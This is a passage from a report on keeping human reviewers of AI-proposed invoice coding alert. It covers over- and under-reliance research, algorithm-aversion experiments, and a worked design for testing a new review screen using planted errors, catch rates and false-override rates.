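Their remedies include regular work without the AI, rotation between tasks, breaks, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also want each output reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from its approval. They support monitoring reviewers with planted errors and override rates, but warn that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may start working to score well on the measures.

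This position paper doesn't test these remedies. Some of its evidence comes from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, and some from an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. An accounts system that proposes one code at a time is also closer to a search engine than to an agent.

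Practice takes so little time that it is worth having even without firmer evidence. If each reviewer coded ten invoices a month by hand, it would take the department five hours in total. If a computer drew those 100 invoices at random from the unreviewed group, they would also make up a third of the monthly spot check.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related outputs together, which might restore some context. A clerk who sees a supplier's 12 invoices side by side could notice that four have gone to a strange account, which is easy to miss when the invoices arrive on different days.

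### Letting people change the output

Everything so far mainly addresses over-reliance, but a team may also rely on AI too little. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, combined simulations with data from more than 300 medical professionals and found that ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time.

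One remedy is to let people adjust the system's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' percentile scores on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. The size of the permitted change hardly mattered in a second experiment, where 71% chose the model when the limit was 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when it was 2.

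In a third experiment, participants learned how large their errors were after the first of two rounds. In the second round, those who chose to adjust the model within 10 percentiles missed by an average of 17.9 percentiles, and those who chose to adjust it freely missed by 20.3. People who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.5. Participants often made the model's forecasts worse, but Dietvorst and colleagues argue that letting them adjust the forecasts can be worthwhile if they would otherwise ignore the model.

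Letting people adjust a model also increased uptake in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals. When participants could adjust the model, 73.9% chose it, compared with 51.1% when they couldn't. Participants' average error was 128 bicycles with no adjustment allowed, 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with free adjustment, while the model's own error was about 80. Showing people how the model worked didn't significantly change their choice or their accuracy.

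All three groups would have done better to leave the model alone. In another experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) found that people chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and that the option to adjust its recommendations raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and their decisions became less accurate overall. Letting people edit a system's recommendations increases its use but doesn't seem to help them see where it is wrong.

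The accounts reviewers can already change any assignment, so they have little to gain from more freedom. A limit on changes would make sense only for outputs on a scale, such as the share of a bill that each of two projects pays. Even then, a limit of ten percentage points would stop a reviewer from fully correcting a split that was 50 points wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues also warn that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the model lacks. For example, a clerk might know that one of the projects closed last month.

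### Testing one change

These experiments can't establish what a traffic light or a ten-second wait would do in a particular office, so the department should test a change before adopting it. As with a reliance drill, the test should measure both the catch rate and the false-override rate. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows why both are needed. With AI help, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where their own answer was wrong, but when the advice was wrong, they gave up a right answer about 35% of the time.

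Suppose a new screen raises the department's catch rate from 60% to 75%. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, reviewers who had only become more suspicious would go from overriding 1% of correct outputs to about 2.8%. For 10,000 invoices and a system that is 95% reliable, the possibilities look like this:

| Result of the change | Catch rate | False-override rate | Missed errors | Needless overrides |
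|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 1% | 200 | 95 |
| More suspicion | 75% | 2.8% | 125 | 266 |
| Better judgement | 75% | 1% | 125 | 95 |
| More trust | 45% | 0.3% | 275 | 29 |

Greater suspicion prevents 75 missed errors but adds 171 needless overrides, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless override. The last row is easy to mistake for an improvement, because reviewers agree with a good system more often and finish sooner. Something similar happened in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the fullest display raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants followed the advice more often.

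The department could run the test over two months, randomly assigning each day to the old or new screen. All ten reviewers would use both, so differences between people wouldn't distort the result. Each screen would handle about 10,000 invoices and 100 planted errors. Checking a random 100 overrides from each screen would show how many were needless, and would take ten hours in all. About 41% of overrides on the new screen would be needless if it had made reviewers more suspicious, compared with 20% if it had improved their judgement.

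Planted errors need the same light or score that a real error would get. If the software gives a correct proposal a green light and testers then swap in a wrong one without updating the light, the test will make the new screen look worse than it is. Testers can avoid this by reusing the system's past errors, as long as the current software rates them again.

The department should also change only one thing at a time and fix the length of the test in advance, so that nobody ends it early because of one good week. With 100 planted errors on each screen, the measured difference in catch rates could be off by about 13 percentage points either way. The test would probably detect a gain of 15 points, but a gain of 5 would be hard to distinguish from chance. In that case, the department would have to run the test for longer or decide whether the new screen is cheap enough to keep anyway.
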